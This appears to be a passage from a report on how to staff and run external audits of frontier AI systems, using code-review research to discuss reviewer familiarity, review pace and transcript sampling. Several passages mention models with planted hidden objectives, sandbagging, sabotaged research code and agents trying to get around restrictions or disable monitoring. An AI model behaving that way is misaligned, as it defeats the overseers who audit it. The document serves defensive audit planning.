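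All 30 reviewers were unfamiliar with the application, so their results can't show whether familiarity matters. The results do suggest that years of programming experience are a poor substitute for directly testing whether someone can find the flaws in question.

Length of service seems to help at first. Researchers at Microsoft analysed about 1.5 million review comments on five large projects, using a program they had trained to recognise useful ones. On four of the projects, the share of useful comments rose during a reviewer's first year with the company and then stayed fairly stable. It rose from 60 to 70 percent on Visual Studio, a set of programming tools, and from 60 to 66 percent on the cloud service Azure. The email server Exchange showed no steady trend.

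The gain mostly stops after a year, which looks more like newcomers learning the company's code and habits than an increase in general skill. If general skill were the main cause, people with ten years of service would probably keep outdoing those with two. "Useful" was also defined broadly enough to include small style corrections that the author agreed to make, which would be superficial findings in an audit.

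### Expertise in a kind of flaw

Reviewers sometimes miss a flaw because they are not looking for it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about security in code review. Most did not mention security unprompted when describing what they focus on, and lack of training was a common problem. In a separate experiment, many developers who had missed a well-known vulnerability found it after the researchers warned them it was there. These developers evidently knew enough to recognise the flaw but had not applied that knowledge.

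Good instructions can therefore partly substitute for expertise. Porter and Votta describe an experiment with 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, who worked in teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements specifications, documents that state what a piece of software should do. Some reviewers searched however they liked, some used a checklist, and others followed a "scenario", a procedure for finding one class of defect. Teammates followed different scenarios.

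The scenario method had the highest detection rate. Reviewers who used it found more of the defects their scenario covered, and no fewer of the others. The checklist was no better than searching freely, perhaps because it listed what to look for but not how to find it.

This result may carry over to audits of safety cases better than most software evidence does, because a safety case is also a document whose errors lie in its reasoning and omissions. But someone has to understand a kind of flaw well enough to write a procedure for finding it. When the flaw is of a new kind, as it often may be in a frontier model, auditors have no such procedure and depend more on their own expertise.

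### Familiarity with the system

In the Microsoft data, familiarity with a file had a larger effect than time at the company. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32 to 37 percent of their comments were useful, depending on the project. For people who had reviewed the file before, the figure was 65 to 71 percent. It kept rising until about the fifth review and then levelled off at 70 to 80 percent.

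Some of this gap comes from how the researchers defined usefulness. First-time reviewers ask more questions about how the code works, and questions that led to no change mostly counted as not useful. But the gap is probably too large for these questions to explain all of it. An auditor's naive question can still be worth asking, because the answer may reveal that nobody has checked something.

Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2016) looked for the effects of familiarity on finished software in *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality*. They studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and four of OpenStack, a cloud-computing platform. For each developer and each module (a directory of code), they calculated two shares for the six months before a release:

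authoring share = changes the developer wrote ÷ all changes to the module

reviewing share = the developer's credit for reviews ÷ all changes to the module

When several people reviewed a change, they split the credit for reviewing it. Suppose a module had 100 changes, of which a developer wrote 3 and reviewed 40 others, each time with one other reviewer. The developer's authoring share is 3 percent, but their reviewing share is 20 percent, because they get half the credit for each of the 40 reviews. Someone who looked only at authorship would wrongly conclude that the developer was unfamiliar with the module.

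Thongtanunam and colleagues set the threshold for a minor contributor at 5 percent. Modules were more likely to have defects after release if a larger proportion of their developers were minor on both measures. This held after the researchers adjusted for other known predictors of defects, such as module size and how much the code had changed.

The study's result is about familiarity, although it describes these reviewers as lacking expertise. It measured recent work on one module, so a leading security specialist who had never touched the module would count as lacking expertise, and so would its original author after six months away.

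Reviewers who know a system can draw on knowledge of code that is not in front of them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers do this, using 92,042 review comments on code changes written by AI agents. About 6.5 percent named existing code outside the change, probably an underestimate because the method missed many such references. Such comments were more common in larger codebases, where a single change shows less of the whole. In one case, an agent edited documentation, and the reviewer pointed out that a function in an untouched file was the more common way to do the job. Many of these comments may concern convenience or consistency, so their number doesn't show how many serious flaws familiarity helps reviewers find.

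### The Chromium OS comparison

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) examined general experience and familiarity together, looking only at security flaws. They compared reviews that caught a flaw with reviews that missed one in Chromium OS, the open-source basis of Google's laptop operating system. They used a case-control design, common in medical research, in which researchers start from the outcome and look back for differences that might explain it.

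To find the successes, they searched the comments in 404,878 reviews for 105 security-related words and checked the matches by hand. This left 516 reviews in which a reviewer had caught a security flaw and the code's author had acknowledged or fixed it. To find the failures, they traced security bugs that the project had later fixed back to the changes that had introduced them, and found 374 reviews that had let such changes through.

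The researchers selected the reviews by outcome, so the sample can show how the two groups differ, but 516 out of 890 is not the project's detection rate. A project that caught nearly all of its flaws and one that caught few could both supply a sample like this.

#### The model

Paul and colleagues started with 18 attributes of each review, covering the code, the people, the review process and the history of the file. They dropped six that closely tracked others and fitted a logistic regression to the remaining 12. If p is the chance that a flaw in the sample was caught, the basic form of the model is:

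log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₂x₁₂

Each x is an attribute and each b is its weight in the model. The odds of catching the flaw are p / (1 − p), and raising an attribute by one unit multiplies them by e^b, the odds ratio. Higher values of an attribute are associated with more catches if its ratio is above 1 and with more misses if it is below 1. The model's AUROC was 0.91, so it would rank a random successful review above a random failure 91 percent of the time. Nine of the attributes made a statistically significant difference.

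| Attribute | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The change was meant to fix a bug | 4.55 |
| Share of the file's earlier reviews in which the reviewer took part | 1.83 |
| Complexity of the file | 1.12 |
| Number of reviews that the author and reviewer had done together | 1.01 |
| Time from the start of the review to its end | 1.01 |
| Number of earlier reviews by the reviewer, on any file | 0.99 |
| Number of review comments on the file | 0.98 |
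| Number of earlier changes to the file | 0.97 |
| Number of directories that the change touched | 0.76 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the size of a ratio depends on the unit. For example, the reviewer's share of earlier reviews can only be between 0 and 1, while a reviewer's total can reach several hundred.

The number of directories was the strongest predictor. Suppose reviewers have a 60 percent chance of catching a flaw in a change to one directory, which is odds of 1.5. If each additional directory multiplied those odds by 0.76, which simplifies the fitted model, the chance would fall to 53 percent with two directories and 33 percent with five. The number of files and the amount of changed code correlated so closely with the number of directories that Paul and colleagues kept only the directory count. The result therefore can't show whether flaws are harder to catch because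 a change is large or because it is spread widely.

Familiarity with the file helped. On the same assumptions, a reviewer who had a 60 percent chance after taking part in none of a file's earlier reviews would have about a 73 percent chance after taking part in all of them.

Reviewers with more general reviewing experience tended to miss more flaws, which surprised the researchers. The odds ratio of 0.99 applies to each earlier review, so 100 reviews would multiply the odds of catching a flaw by about 0.37. Because the published ratio is rounded, the true multiplier over 100 reviews could be from about 0.22 to 0.61, which would reduce a 60 percent chance of catching a flaw to between 25 and 48 percent. The number of earlier reviews was also closely correlated with how much code the reviewer had written, so the finding covers both reviewing and coding experience.

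#### Which flaws escaped

Whether reviewers had caught a flaw depended heavily on its type. They had caught all 53 uses of functions known to be dangerous and 71 of 75 failures to release a resource properly, but only 9 of 81 failures to check input and 3 of 65 uses of a resource after the program had given it up. Paul and colleagues observe that a reviewer can spot the first two types from a few lines of code. Spotting the other two tends to require running the program or understanding much more of it.

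The sampling method may exaggerate this contrast. The researchers' search words included the names of several dangerous functions, which made it easy to find cases where reviewers had caught that type of flaw. A missed flaw entered the sample only if someone later reported it as a security bug. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it is bad news for outside auditors, because newcomers are weakest at finding flaws that require a broad understanding of the system.

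#### Why might experienced reviewers miss more?

Paul and colleagues suggest that people who review a lot may grow tired and less careful. They can't test this with their model because it uses lifetime totals, so 500 reviews in one year count the same as 500 in eight. The underlying records are dated, though, so someone could count how much each reviewer had done in the preceding week or month. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, since a 2015 study by Oleksii Kononenko and colleagues, cited by Farrag, found that review quality was associated with reviewers' workload, as well as with their experience and participation.

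Busy reviewers may also spend less time on each change. The model includes the time from a review's start to its end, but a change can wait unread for three days and then get five minutes of attention. Testing this explanation would require data on how long people spent reading.

Finding security flaws probably also takes special skills that ordinary reviewing doesn't teach, but this doesn't explain why more experienced reviewers did worse here. If ordinary reviewing taught people nothing about security, experience should make no difference.

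Experienced reviewers may get harder changes. The statistical model adjusts for file complexity and the spread of the change, but not for the type of flaw, even though some types escaped far more often than others. Paul and colleagues classified every flaw, so comparing reviewers on flaws of the same type could test this explanation.

### Hard code or poor review?

Good reviewers can look bad if they are assigned harder code. Suppose two groups each review code containing 100 flaws, and the experienced group gets most of the difficult code. That group may find fewer flaws even if its reviewers are better.

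| | Easy flaws found | Hard flaws found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewers | 16 of 20 (80%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 40 of 100 |
| Less experienced reviewers | 56 of 80 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 60 of 100 |

The experienced reviewers are better at finding both easy and hard flaws, yet they find fewer overall. A researcher who could not tell the two kinds apart would conclude that experience makes reviewers worse at finding flaws.

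Observational studies can have this problem because people rarely assign reviews at random. In the open-source projects that Rigby and colleagues studied, reviewers mostly chose changes in their own areas of expertise. The Lucent researchers drew their teams at random, so their evidence of differences between individuals deserves more trust than its age and small scale might suggest.

In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce earlier work by Shane McIntosh and colleagues that had linked weak review to later defects in Qt and other software. Using the same data and methods for Qt, they could not confirm that measures of review predicted defects. Models without those measures fitted the data as well or better.

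Krutauz and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Google's Chrome browser, with similar results. The measures of review that seemed to matter changed from one release to the next and with the other variables in the model. The most reliable predictors were the number of earlier defects, the size of the component and who had written the code. When the researchers discussed the results with McIntosh, he agreed that measures of review were unlikely to explain more than the traditional measures.

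Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how the variables depended on one another, and found no direct link between the review measures and later defects. For example, changes that reviewers approved without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects and went on to have more. Someone who looked only at the lack of discussion and the later defects would wrongly blame the reviewers.

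Who reviews the code may still matter, because the records contain only rough measures, such as the number of comments or a reviewer's past activity, and these can be the same for careful and careless reviewers. But the failure by Krutauz and colleagues to reproduce earlier work weakens the finding about unfamiliar developers in Qt and OpenStack, which shares a project, a co-author and a broadly similar method with that work. Perhaps modules undergoing major changes attract many occasional contributors and also have more defects.

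The evidence for familiarity is still better than the evidence for general experience. It is consistent across the Microsoft comments, the defects in Qt and OpenStack, and the security flaws in Chromium OS, and no single bias obviously explains all of these findings.

### Matching auditors to the risk

The auditing games described earlier, in which teams or AI agents looked for planted flaws in models, compared levels of access or sets of tools. They did not compare experts with non-experts, so they can't show how much expertise helps in an AI audit.

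A direct test would need many auditors. Suppose specialists notice a planted flaw 50 percent of the time and generalists 30 percent. Researchers would need about 90 independent attempts from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A game with one team of three or four people is far too small. Until someone runs a larger test, advice on choosing AI auditors must rely on the software evidence and on what each kind of audit requires.

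Different audits need very different expertise. Judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires biologists who can tell working instructions from ones that only sound plausible. Attacking the systems that monitor AI agents requires security engineers. Investigating whether a model is hiding its abilities requires people who have trained models and know how detection tools can give wrong results, as the probes did when they raised false alarms in the sandbagging game.

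Sometimes the relevant expertise has little to do with AI. METR's reviewers had to understand how questionnaires go wrong in order to see that Anthropic's staff survey was too coarse. Even an excellent machine-learning researcher might have gone straight to the results without examining the survey's design. An organisation commissioning an audit should therefore list the kinds of flaw that would change its decision before it recruits reviewers, then check that someone on the team has already found flaws of each kind.

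### How outsiders become familiar with a system

External auditors are usually much less familiar with the system at first than the developer's staff. They can become more familiar with it by reading internal documents, interviewing the people who built it and returning for later audits.

Auditors can read a system's documentation quickly, but it may not match the system that is running. Interviews can reveal which parts have changed and which ones the staff distrust, but only if the auditors know what to ask. Repeat engagements let auditors compare a system with its earlier versions, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4. But a developer may replace its models and monitoring within months, so auditors' knowledge of a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than their knowledge of how the company makes decisions.

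In the Microsoft results, reviewers made most of their gains within about five reviews of a file. A frontier developer's training and monitoring systems are far larger than a file, so the figure of five doesn't apply to them. But auditors' gains might also come early, in which case even a second or third engagement would be much more productive than the first.

Learning the system also takes time away from testing. If auditors need a week to learn it, they spend a third of a three-week audit doing so, but only about 6 percent of a four-month one. For a short audit, it may be better to hire people who already know the system, or to choose a question that requires little knowledge of it.

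AI reviewers can also be unfamiliar with the system they review, even if they know a lot about programming. In *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, Yang, Gao and colleagues point out that language models often review code without knowing the project's history or design constraints.

### The cost of familiarity

People who know a system well also tend to know the common beliefs about it, some of which may be wrong. Braz and Bacchelli found that developers may disregard security during a review because of assumptions about the application they work on. A reviewer who is sure that a program receives data only from trusted sources has no reason to check how it handles untrusted data.

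Closeness to a system can also change what people look for. At Lucent, the compiler's developers raised more issues on average than reviewers from other projects, but a very high percentage of their issues concerned ease of maintenance. Porter and colleagues suggest that the developers cared more about this because they would have to keep working with the code. Similarly, staff at an AI company may notice what makes a monitoring system annoying to use but overlook a way to evade it.

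Knowing the code seems to matter more than belonging to the team that wrote it, so outsiders who know the relevant part of the system need not be at a disadvantage. At Microsoft, the share of review comments that were useful was slightly higher for reviewers from a different team than for the author's own teammates, although the difference was mostly under 1.5 percentage points.

External auditors can absorb a developer's assumptions even if they have no financial tie to it. They spend weeks talking to its staff, learn its vocabulary and come to see why each compromise seemed reasonable. Suppose the staff and the auditors each miss 40 percent of the serious flaws. If their misses are unrelated, 16 percent of the flaws go undetected. If the auditors share the staff's assumptions and miss exactly the same flaws, 40 percent go undetected, and the audit finds no serious flaws that the staff had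 missed.

The software evidence doesn't show how much familiarity is too much, and the answer probably depends on the flaw. More familiarity is likely to help reviewers find a mistake in how several systems interact, but it is less likely to help them find a bad assumption that everyone in the company shares.

A sensible team would therefore include some people who have audited the developer before and at least one who has not. It helps if the newcomer reads the safety case before meeting the staff and writes down every step that seems to need an explanation, because many of those steps will seem obvious after a week of briefings.

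## How much to review, how fast, and what to leave to AI tools

Even well-chosen reviewers miss flaws when they have too much to read or too little time. A popular rule among software teams is to review at most 400 lines of code at a time, at no more than 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The rule owes much of its popularity to a study at Cisco Systems.

### The Cisco study

The study followed the team that developed MeetingPlace, Cisco's software for audio and video conferences, for ten months ending in May 2006. The team's 50 developers, on three continents, reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. They used a tool from Smart Bear Software that recorded the length of each change and the hours people spent on it. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, Smart Bear's own summary, reports 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines. That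 averages 1,280 lines per review, more than three times the maximum the company later recommended, though a few very large changes could have raised the average.

Developers could also log defects in the tool, but the researchers did not fully trust those entries. According to mikeconley.ca's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, they drew 300 reviews at random and counted the defects themselves by reading the discussions. They counted as a defect any code change that would not have happened without the review, which could include renaming a variable. Reviewers found no defects in 61 percent of the sample. The average was 32 defects per thousand lines.

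Smart Bear based its advice on how the number of defects found per line of code varied. This rate fell steeply for changes longer than 200 lines, so the company called 200 a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, the rate was below average in 87 percent of cases, so the company recommended reading 300 to 500 lines an hour. Its limit on review time follows partly from the other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes an hour. Smart Bear treated the agreement between the three limits as support for the whole study, but it is only arithmetic. However, the company also reported that reviewers found much less after about an hour.

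### The trouble with defect density

Smart Bear sold the software the developers were using, which is a reason to check its conclusions but not to dismiss them. A more serious problem is that nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so nobody could calculate a detection rate. Smart Bear used defect density in its place:

defect density = 1,000 × defects found ÷ lines reviewed

A reviewer who finds five defects in 100 lines has a density of 50 per thousand lines, while one who finds five in 1,000 lines has a density of 5. The second reviewer looks ten times worse, but whether that is fair depends on how many defects each piece of code contained. The last two columns of this table are invented.

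| Change under review | Defects found | Density | Defects actually present | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lines | 5 | 50 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 lines, just as buggy | 5 | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| 1,000 lines, mostly routine code | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50% |

Defect density can't distinguish the second row from the third. It also falls automatically as size increases, because size is the denominator. SmartBear still advertises that density is "almost zero after 400" lines, but if a reviewer always found five defects, density would be 12.5 per thousand lines at 400 lines and would keep falling as the code got longer. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) warned that an earlier study had this problem, with code size on both sides of its equation.

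The advice on pace has the same weakness. Dividing both parts of the formula by the hours spent gives:

defect density = 1,000 × defects found per hour ÷ lines read per hour

Smart Bear tells teams to expect about 15 defects an hour. At 450 lines an hour, that is 33 defects per thousand lines, almost exactly the sample average. Reviewers who read faster than that would tend to find fewer defects per line than average, even if they found as many per hour as everyone else. In the Cisco data, many apparently did, since 94 percent of reviews produced fewer than 20 defects an hour whatever their size, and Smart Bear itself described the hourly rate as constant.

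Smart Bear also interpreted low defect density in two opposite ways. In long or fast reviews, it took low density to mean that the reviewers had missed things. But density was also very low in the 15 percent or so of reviews where the code's author had added explanatory notes for the reviewers, and Smart Bear concluded that these authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. It had read 300 of these reviews and seen reviewers argue with the notes, so it may be right. The person who reviewed the study at mikeconley.ca suspected instead that guiding people through the code makes them less inclined to disagree. Auditors who are guided through a safety case may be affected in the same way.

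SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* says that a review at the recommended size and pace should find 70 to 90 percent of defects, but it doesn't explain how the total number of defects was determined.

### What survives

Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting the defects themselves. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli did this with 50 participants, nearly all professional developers. Each reviewed one small and two large changes to a program they had never worked on. On average, they found 59 percent of the defects in the small change and 35 percent in the large ones.

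The defects in the large changes might have been harder to find, so the researchers also compared a single type, in which the programmer passes two values to a function in the wrong order. Reviewers caught it 76 percent of the time in the small change, and caught one defect of this type 36 percent of the time in the first large change.

Everyone did the small review first, so tiredness could explain some of the gap. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because people spotted the swapped values about as well in their second large review as in their first. They found fewer defects overall in the second, but they spent an average of 21 minutes on it, down from 30, so they seem to have stopped sooner rather than searched less well. The results may overstate how well people do on large reviews, since 42 of the 92 people who submitted the small review never finished the other two.

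So people do find a smaller share of the flaws when they review more at once, but nothing special seems to happen at the suggested limits of 200 or 400 lines. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, as well as a developer who gives up at 50.

#### Time matters more than size

Laitenberger and colleagues analysed 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg that developed optical networks. They wanted to know whether the number of defects found depended more on the size of the material or on preparation effort, meaning the total hours reviewers spent studying it before they met. They expected diminishing returns, so they fitted curves of this form:

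defects found = a × effort^b, with b between 0 and 1

If b were 0.5, for example, a team would need four times as long to find twice as many defects. The table gives the strength of each relationship in standardised units, so that effort and size can be compared. A value of 0.77 means that a rise of one standard deviation in effort was associated with a rise of 0.77 standard deviations in defects found, both on a logarithmic scale.

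| | Specifications (145) | Designs (94) | Code (101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation effort | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Size, at equal effort | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Size, including the extra effort it attracts | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

Effort mattered more than size, and for code, size had no statistically significant effect when effort was equal. Larger documents got more preparation, but far less than in proportion to their size, so a manager who doubles the number of pages shouldn't assume the team will spend twice as long preparing.

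These are observational data, and reviewers may have spent longer on material because they kept finding defects in it. The researchers also counted both minor and major defects. But *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) reports a compatible result for developers who reviewed their own programs. Pace affected the share of defects they removed even after Kemerer and Paulk allowed for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

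#### Splitting the work is not enough

Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether splitting up a change, an obvious remedy for large reviews, helps reviewers find defects. They gave 28 developers and students a change of about 100 lines containing three planted defects. Half received it as one piece and half as two, divided by purpose. Both groups spent about the same time on it. The one-piece group found 20 defects between them and the two-piece group found 17, a difference well within chance.

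Splitting did reduce false alarms, from six to one. The change under review was small, so the experiment can't show what happens when someone divides a very large one. It does suggest that dividing the material without adding time may reduce false alarms without uncovering more flaws. Dividing it can also hide flaws that reviewers can find only by comparing two parts, such as when a safety case relies on a monitor that a configuration file switches off.

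#### What comes last gets less attention

Review tools usually list changed files alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan et al., 2022) reports an experiment with 106 participants and two types of defect. The odds of detecting one type were 64 percent lower when its file came last instead of first. Position had no clear effect on detection of the other type.

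*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 changes from 182 open-source projects. The study checked whether the next change to each file fixed a bug and, if it did, assumed that the earlier review had missed something. The next change fixed a bug in 56.7 percent of the files listed first and 61.5 percent of those listed 30th.

The difference is small, and some of it may have nothing to do with order. A file can be 30th only in a change with at least 30 files, so the comparison is partly between large changes and changes of every size. The next bug fix may also concern an old bug that the earlier change did not touch. The experiment is better evidence that order matters, at least for some defects.

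In the same data, reviewers gave each file less attention as changes grew. Each additional file in a change lowered the odds that any given file would get a comment by about 8.7 percent. If a file has a 50 percent chance of a comment, adding ten more files to the change cuts that to about 29 percent. This fits the Chromium OS finding that reviewers missed more security flaws in changes spread over many directories. Files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments, so comments did not guarantee quality.

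Rahman and colleagues also found that changes of about ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes. The rate was 35 percent at exactly ten files and around 60 percent for the smallest and largest changes. Perhaps very small changes give reviewers too little context, but the dip at ten is suspiciously sharp, and the researchers advise against treating ten files as a target.

An audit team can easily control the order in which it reads documents. It can put the most important material first and have different people start in different places, so that the same document isn't always left until the end of the day.

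### How much an audit team can read

An AI audit covers documents, test results, the code and settings of monitoring systems, and transcripts of what the model did, so the amount of material can't be measured in a single unit like lines of code. People can read most of the documents, but there are usually far too many transcripts to read.

Suppose four auditors have 15 working days. Each spends four hours a day on careful reading and the rest on interviews, testing and writing, so together they have 240 hours for reading. The developer provides 300 pages of safety documents, 20,000 lines of monitoring code, reports on 40 tests and 20,000 transcripts. Each transcript has 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

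The quantities in the table are invented, but the software studies give a rough guide to a realistic pace. At the Lucent site, the median specification had 24 pages, and a typical review took about seven person-hours, including the meeting. The most common team had three reviewers, so each spent a little over two hours, or roughly an hour per ten pages. For code, 400 lines an hour is within Smart Bear's range. For transcripts, the table assumes 250 words a minute, which is fast for text that someone has to understand and not just read.

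| Material | Amount | Pace per hour | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | 300 pages | 10 pages | 30 |
| Monitoring code | 20,000 lines | 400 lines | 50 |
| Test reports | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Transcripts | 100 million tokens | 20,000 tokens | 5,000 |

Having one auditor read each document, test report and part of the code takes 120 hours. The remaining 120 hours are enough to read 480 transcripts, or 2.4 percent of the total. Reading every transcript would take the four auditors more than a year of working days. Doubling the team would triple the number of transcripts they could read, because the other material would still take 120 hours, but that is only about 7 percent of the total.

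An auditor who reports reviewing 20,000 transcripts in three weeks has either skimmed them or used software. Readers of the audit report need to know which method the auditor used and what share of the transcripts a person actually read.

### Choosing what to read

The team can ask a narrower question, sample at random, sample where the risk seems highest or have an AI model read everything first. To compare the options, suppose that 20 of the 20,000 transcripts show something seriously wrong, and that a person who reads one of those always notices. If the auditors read a share s of a pile that contains k bad transcripts, then roughly:

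chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^k

| Method | Bad transcripts found on average | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 480 at random | 0.5 | 38% |
| 480 from a high-risk group of 2,000 that contains 14 of the 20 | 3.4 | 98% |
| 480 from a high-risk group of 2,000 that contains only 1 | 0.2 | 24% |
| AI flags 70% of the bad ones and 2% of the others; people read all the flags | 14 | Nearly 100% |

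**Random sampling** is a poor way to find rare problems, but it is the only one of these methods that supports a conclusion about the full set of transcripts. If the auditors read 480 random transcripts and find nothing, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 125 of the 20,000 contain the problem. That might be reassuring for a minor fault, but not for attempts to disable monitoring.

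Random checks might also improve behaviour, if staff don't know in advance what the auditors will pick. SmartBear reports that checking 20 to 33 percent of the code at Cisco lowered defect density, which it attributes to programmers taking more care because someone might look. Here too, low density could mean something other than more careful work.

**Sampling by risk** finds much more than random sampling if the auditors guess correctly where the risk is. They might choose transcripts in which an agent had access to passwords, ran for many hours without supervision or set off an alarm. If they guess badly, they do worse than random, as the third row of the table shows. Either way, they can't infer from three bad transcripts in a high-risk group how many there are elsewhere.

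If the team reads 380 high-risk transcripts and 100 random ones, the chance of success in the good case falls only from 98 to about 95 percent. A hundred random transcripts are too few to reveal rare problems, but they can show that the auditors have badly misjudged what ordinary transcripts look like.

**Narrowing the question** is often the best use of a small team. "Is the model safe in internal use?" covers all 20,000 transcripts. "Did any agent with access to production systems try to get around its restrictions in August?" might cover 400, which the team could read in full. The team could then answer the narrower question, but would know nothing about July and would have to make that clear in the report. A developer that suspects there was trouble in July has a reason to suggest August, so the auditors should look over the whole collection and then choose the question themselves.

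**Delegating to AI** looks best in the table, but the result depends heavily on the assumed false alarm rate. If the AI flags 2 percent of the harmless transcripts, it produces about 400 false alarms, which people can check in roughly 100 hours. At 10 percent, it would produce about 2,000, and checking them would take 500 hours, more than the team has.

### AI tools as reviewers

SRLabs, a company that audits software security, reported in *Enhancing our Code Audits with AI* (2025) that about 80 percent of the problems its AI tools flagged were false alarms. The tools caught a handful of real problems, some severe, that the human auditors would have missed, but they failed to find most of the critical vulnerabilities that the humans had found. They did worst on flaws that spanned several files or in which one part of the program broke a security assumption made in another.

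This is one company's experience from June 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. In the same article, SRLabs predicted that a well-tuned model might replace a junior auditor on some standard tasks by 2026.

Researchers measured newer models in 2026 with Auditing Sabotage Bench, a set of nine machine-learning research codebases. Each has an honest version and one or two sabotaged versions, each with a deliberately planted flaw that changes the main result. An auditor receives one version, estimates the chance that it is sabotaged and ranks up to five proposed fixes. Half of the versions the auditors saw were sabotaged.

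| | Best AI auditor (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | People assisted by AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (0.5 is chance) | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Right fix ranked first | 42% | 38% |
| Right fix among the top five | 53% | 54% |

The people did slightly worse on the first two measures and about the same on the third. They had only two hours for each codebase, started with an AI model's report and relied heavily on AI to understand the code, so the result doesn't show that human judgement adds nothing. A specialist with a week might do much better, but nobody tested that.

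Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors were too suspicious overall, and put the chance of sabotage above 50 percent for most of the codebases they saw. Real research code contains many oddities that look suspicious but are harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 erred the other way, often putting the chance below 50 percent even when it had proposed the correct fix. An audit team should therefore ask an AI tool not only whether something is wrong but also for a specific, ranked list of suspected flaws. The list gives people something to check, and may include the real flaw even when the tool's overall verdict is wrong.

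An AUROC of 0.77 is also far below what the transcript example requires. A detector at that level might catch 70 percent of the bad cases while flagging 30 percent of the good ones. With 20,000 transcripts, that would mean about 6,000 flags and 1,500 hours of checking. The actual false-alarm rate could be lower, because transcripts may be easier to judge than research code and today's best models are stronger than the three in the benchmark. A team that plans to delegate its reading should measure that rate before estimating how many hours the checking will take.

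#### Agents that audit models

An AI agent can also question the model under audit and run its own tests. Anthropic built several such agents in 2025 and tested one on the model with a hidden objective that Samuel Marks and colleagues had used in an auditing game with human teams. The agent found the objective in about one in eight runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the rate rose to 42 percent. Because an agent's runs are easy to repeat, even a weak auditor may be useful.

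With the best tools, the AuditBench agent succeeded in more than half of its audits. But it had ten guesses per audit, so a success could include nine false leads, and someone would have to investigate all ten guesses. Every model in the experiment also had something planted in it, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a model with nothing planted. Human auditors can make false accusations too, as they did in the sandbagging game.

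#### Before relying on a tool

SRLabs chooses its models by testing them on difficult, real problems from the kind of software it is about to audit, because the best model on general benchmarks is often not the best for the job. An AI audit team can similarly test a tool on a few dozen transcripts that people have already classified. This takes little work and shows whether the tool misses many of the bad ones.

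Confidentiality limits which AI tools auditors can use. SRLabs sends open-source code to commercial AI services but keeps clients' private code off them, and it estimated that its own server for the most capable models would cost more than $500,000. Transcripts from inside an AI company are at least as sensitive as that code, so the developer may insist that auditors use its own models on its own machines. A model would then be reading transcripts of closely related models. It could easily overlook the same problems they do, though nothing here shows that it would deliberately hide their flaws. If possible, auditors should run at least part of the material through another company's model.

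The best order of work depends on the amount of material. SRLabs uses AI to summarise a program, then looks for vulnerabilities by hand before using AI for a second review. This order keeps plausible false alarms from misleading the auditors. It suits the 300 pages of documents in the example, but with 20,000 transcripts the AI review has to come first, as in the outside investigators' analysis of transcripts at OpenAI.

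### What people should still check by hand

Human reviewers should read the main safety argument in full before seeing any AI summary of it. It is short compared with the rest of the material, and the flaws that matter are often assumptions stated in one place and broken in another, a kind of flaw that SRLabs' tools handled badly. Reviewers should also read the original material behind the two or three pieces of evidence that the conclusion depends on, such as the scoring rules of a test or the wording of a survey.

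Experimental design needs the same attention. On Auditing Sabotage Bench, the best AI auditor found nearly all the plain errors in code and mathematics, but both AI and human auditors were noticeably worse at correcting poor choices in experimental design. Someone who has run similar experiments should check whether each important test could have come out badly for the developer, because a good result means little if it could not.

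A person should confirm every serious AI-generated finding from the original evidence before it goes into a report. Developers who receive four false findings for every true one will reasonably stop reading them carefully.

Reviewers can more easily forget to check the transcripts that the AI did not flag. In the example, checking the flags takes about 103 of the 120 hours, which leaves time to read about 65 unflagged transcripts chosen at random. That is too few to prove that the tool missed nothing, but if even one of them shows an agent working around its restrictions, the tool has probably missed many more, and the team should stop relying on it.

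## How many reviewers to use, and how to estimate what they missed

Whoever commissions an audit can spend extra money on more time for the same auditors or on more auditors. More auditors help because one person may notice what another has missed. Suppose each reviewer has a chance p of noticing a flaw, and one reviewer's success or failure doesn't affect the chances of the others. Then the chance that at least one of n reviewers finds it is:

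P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

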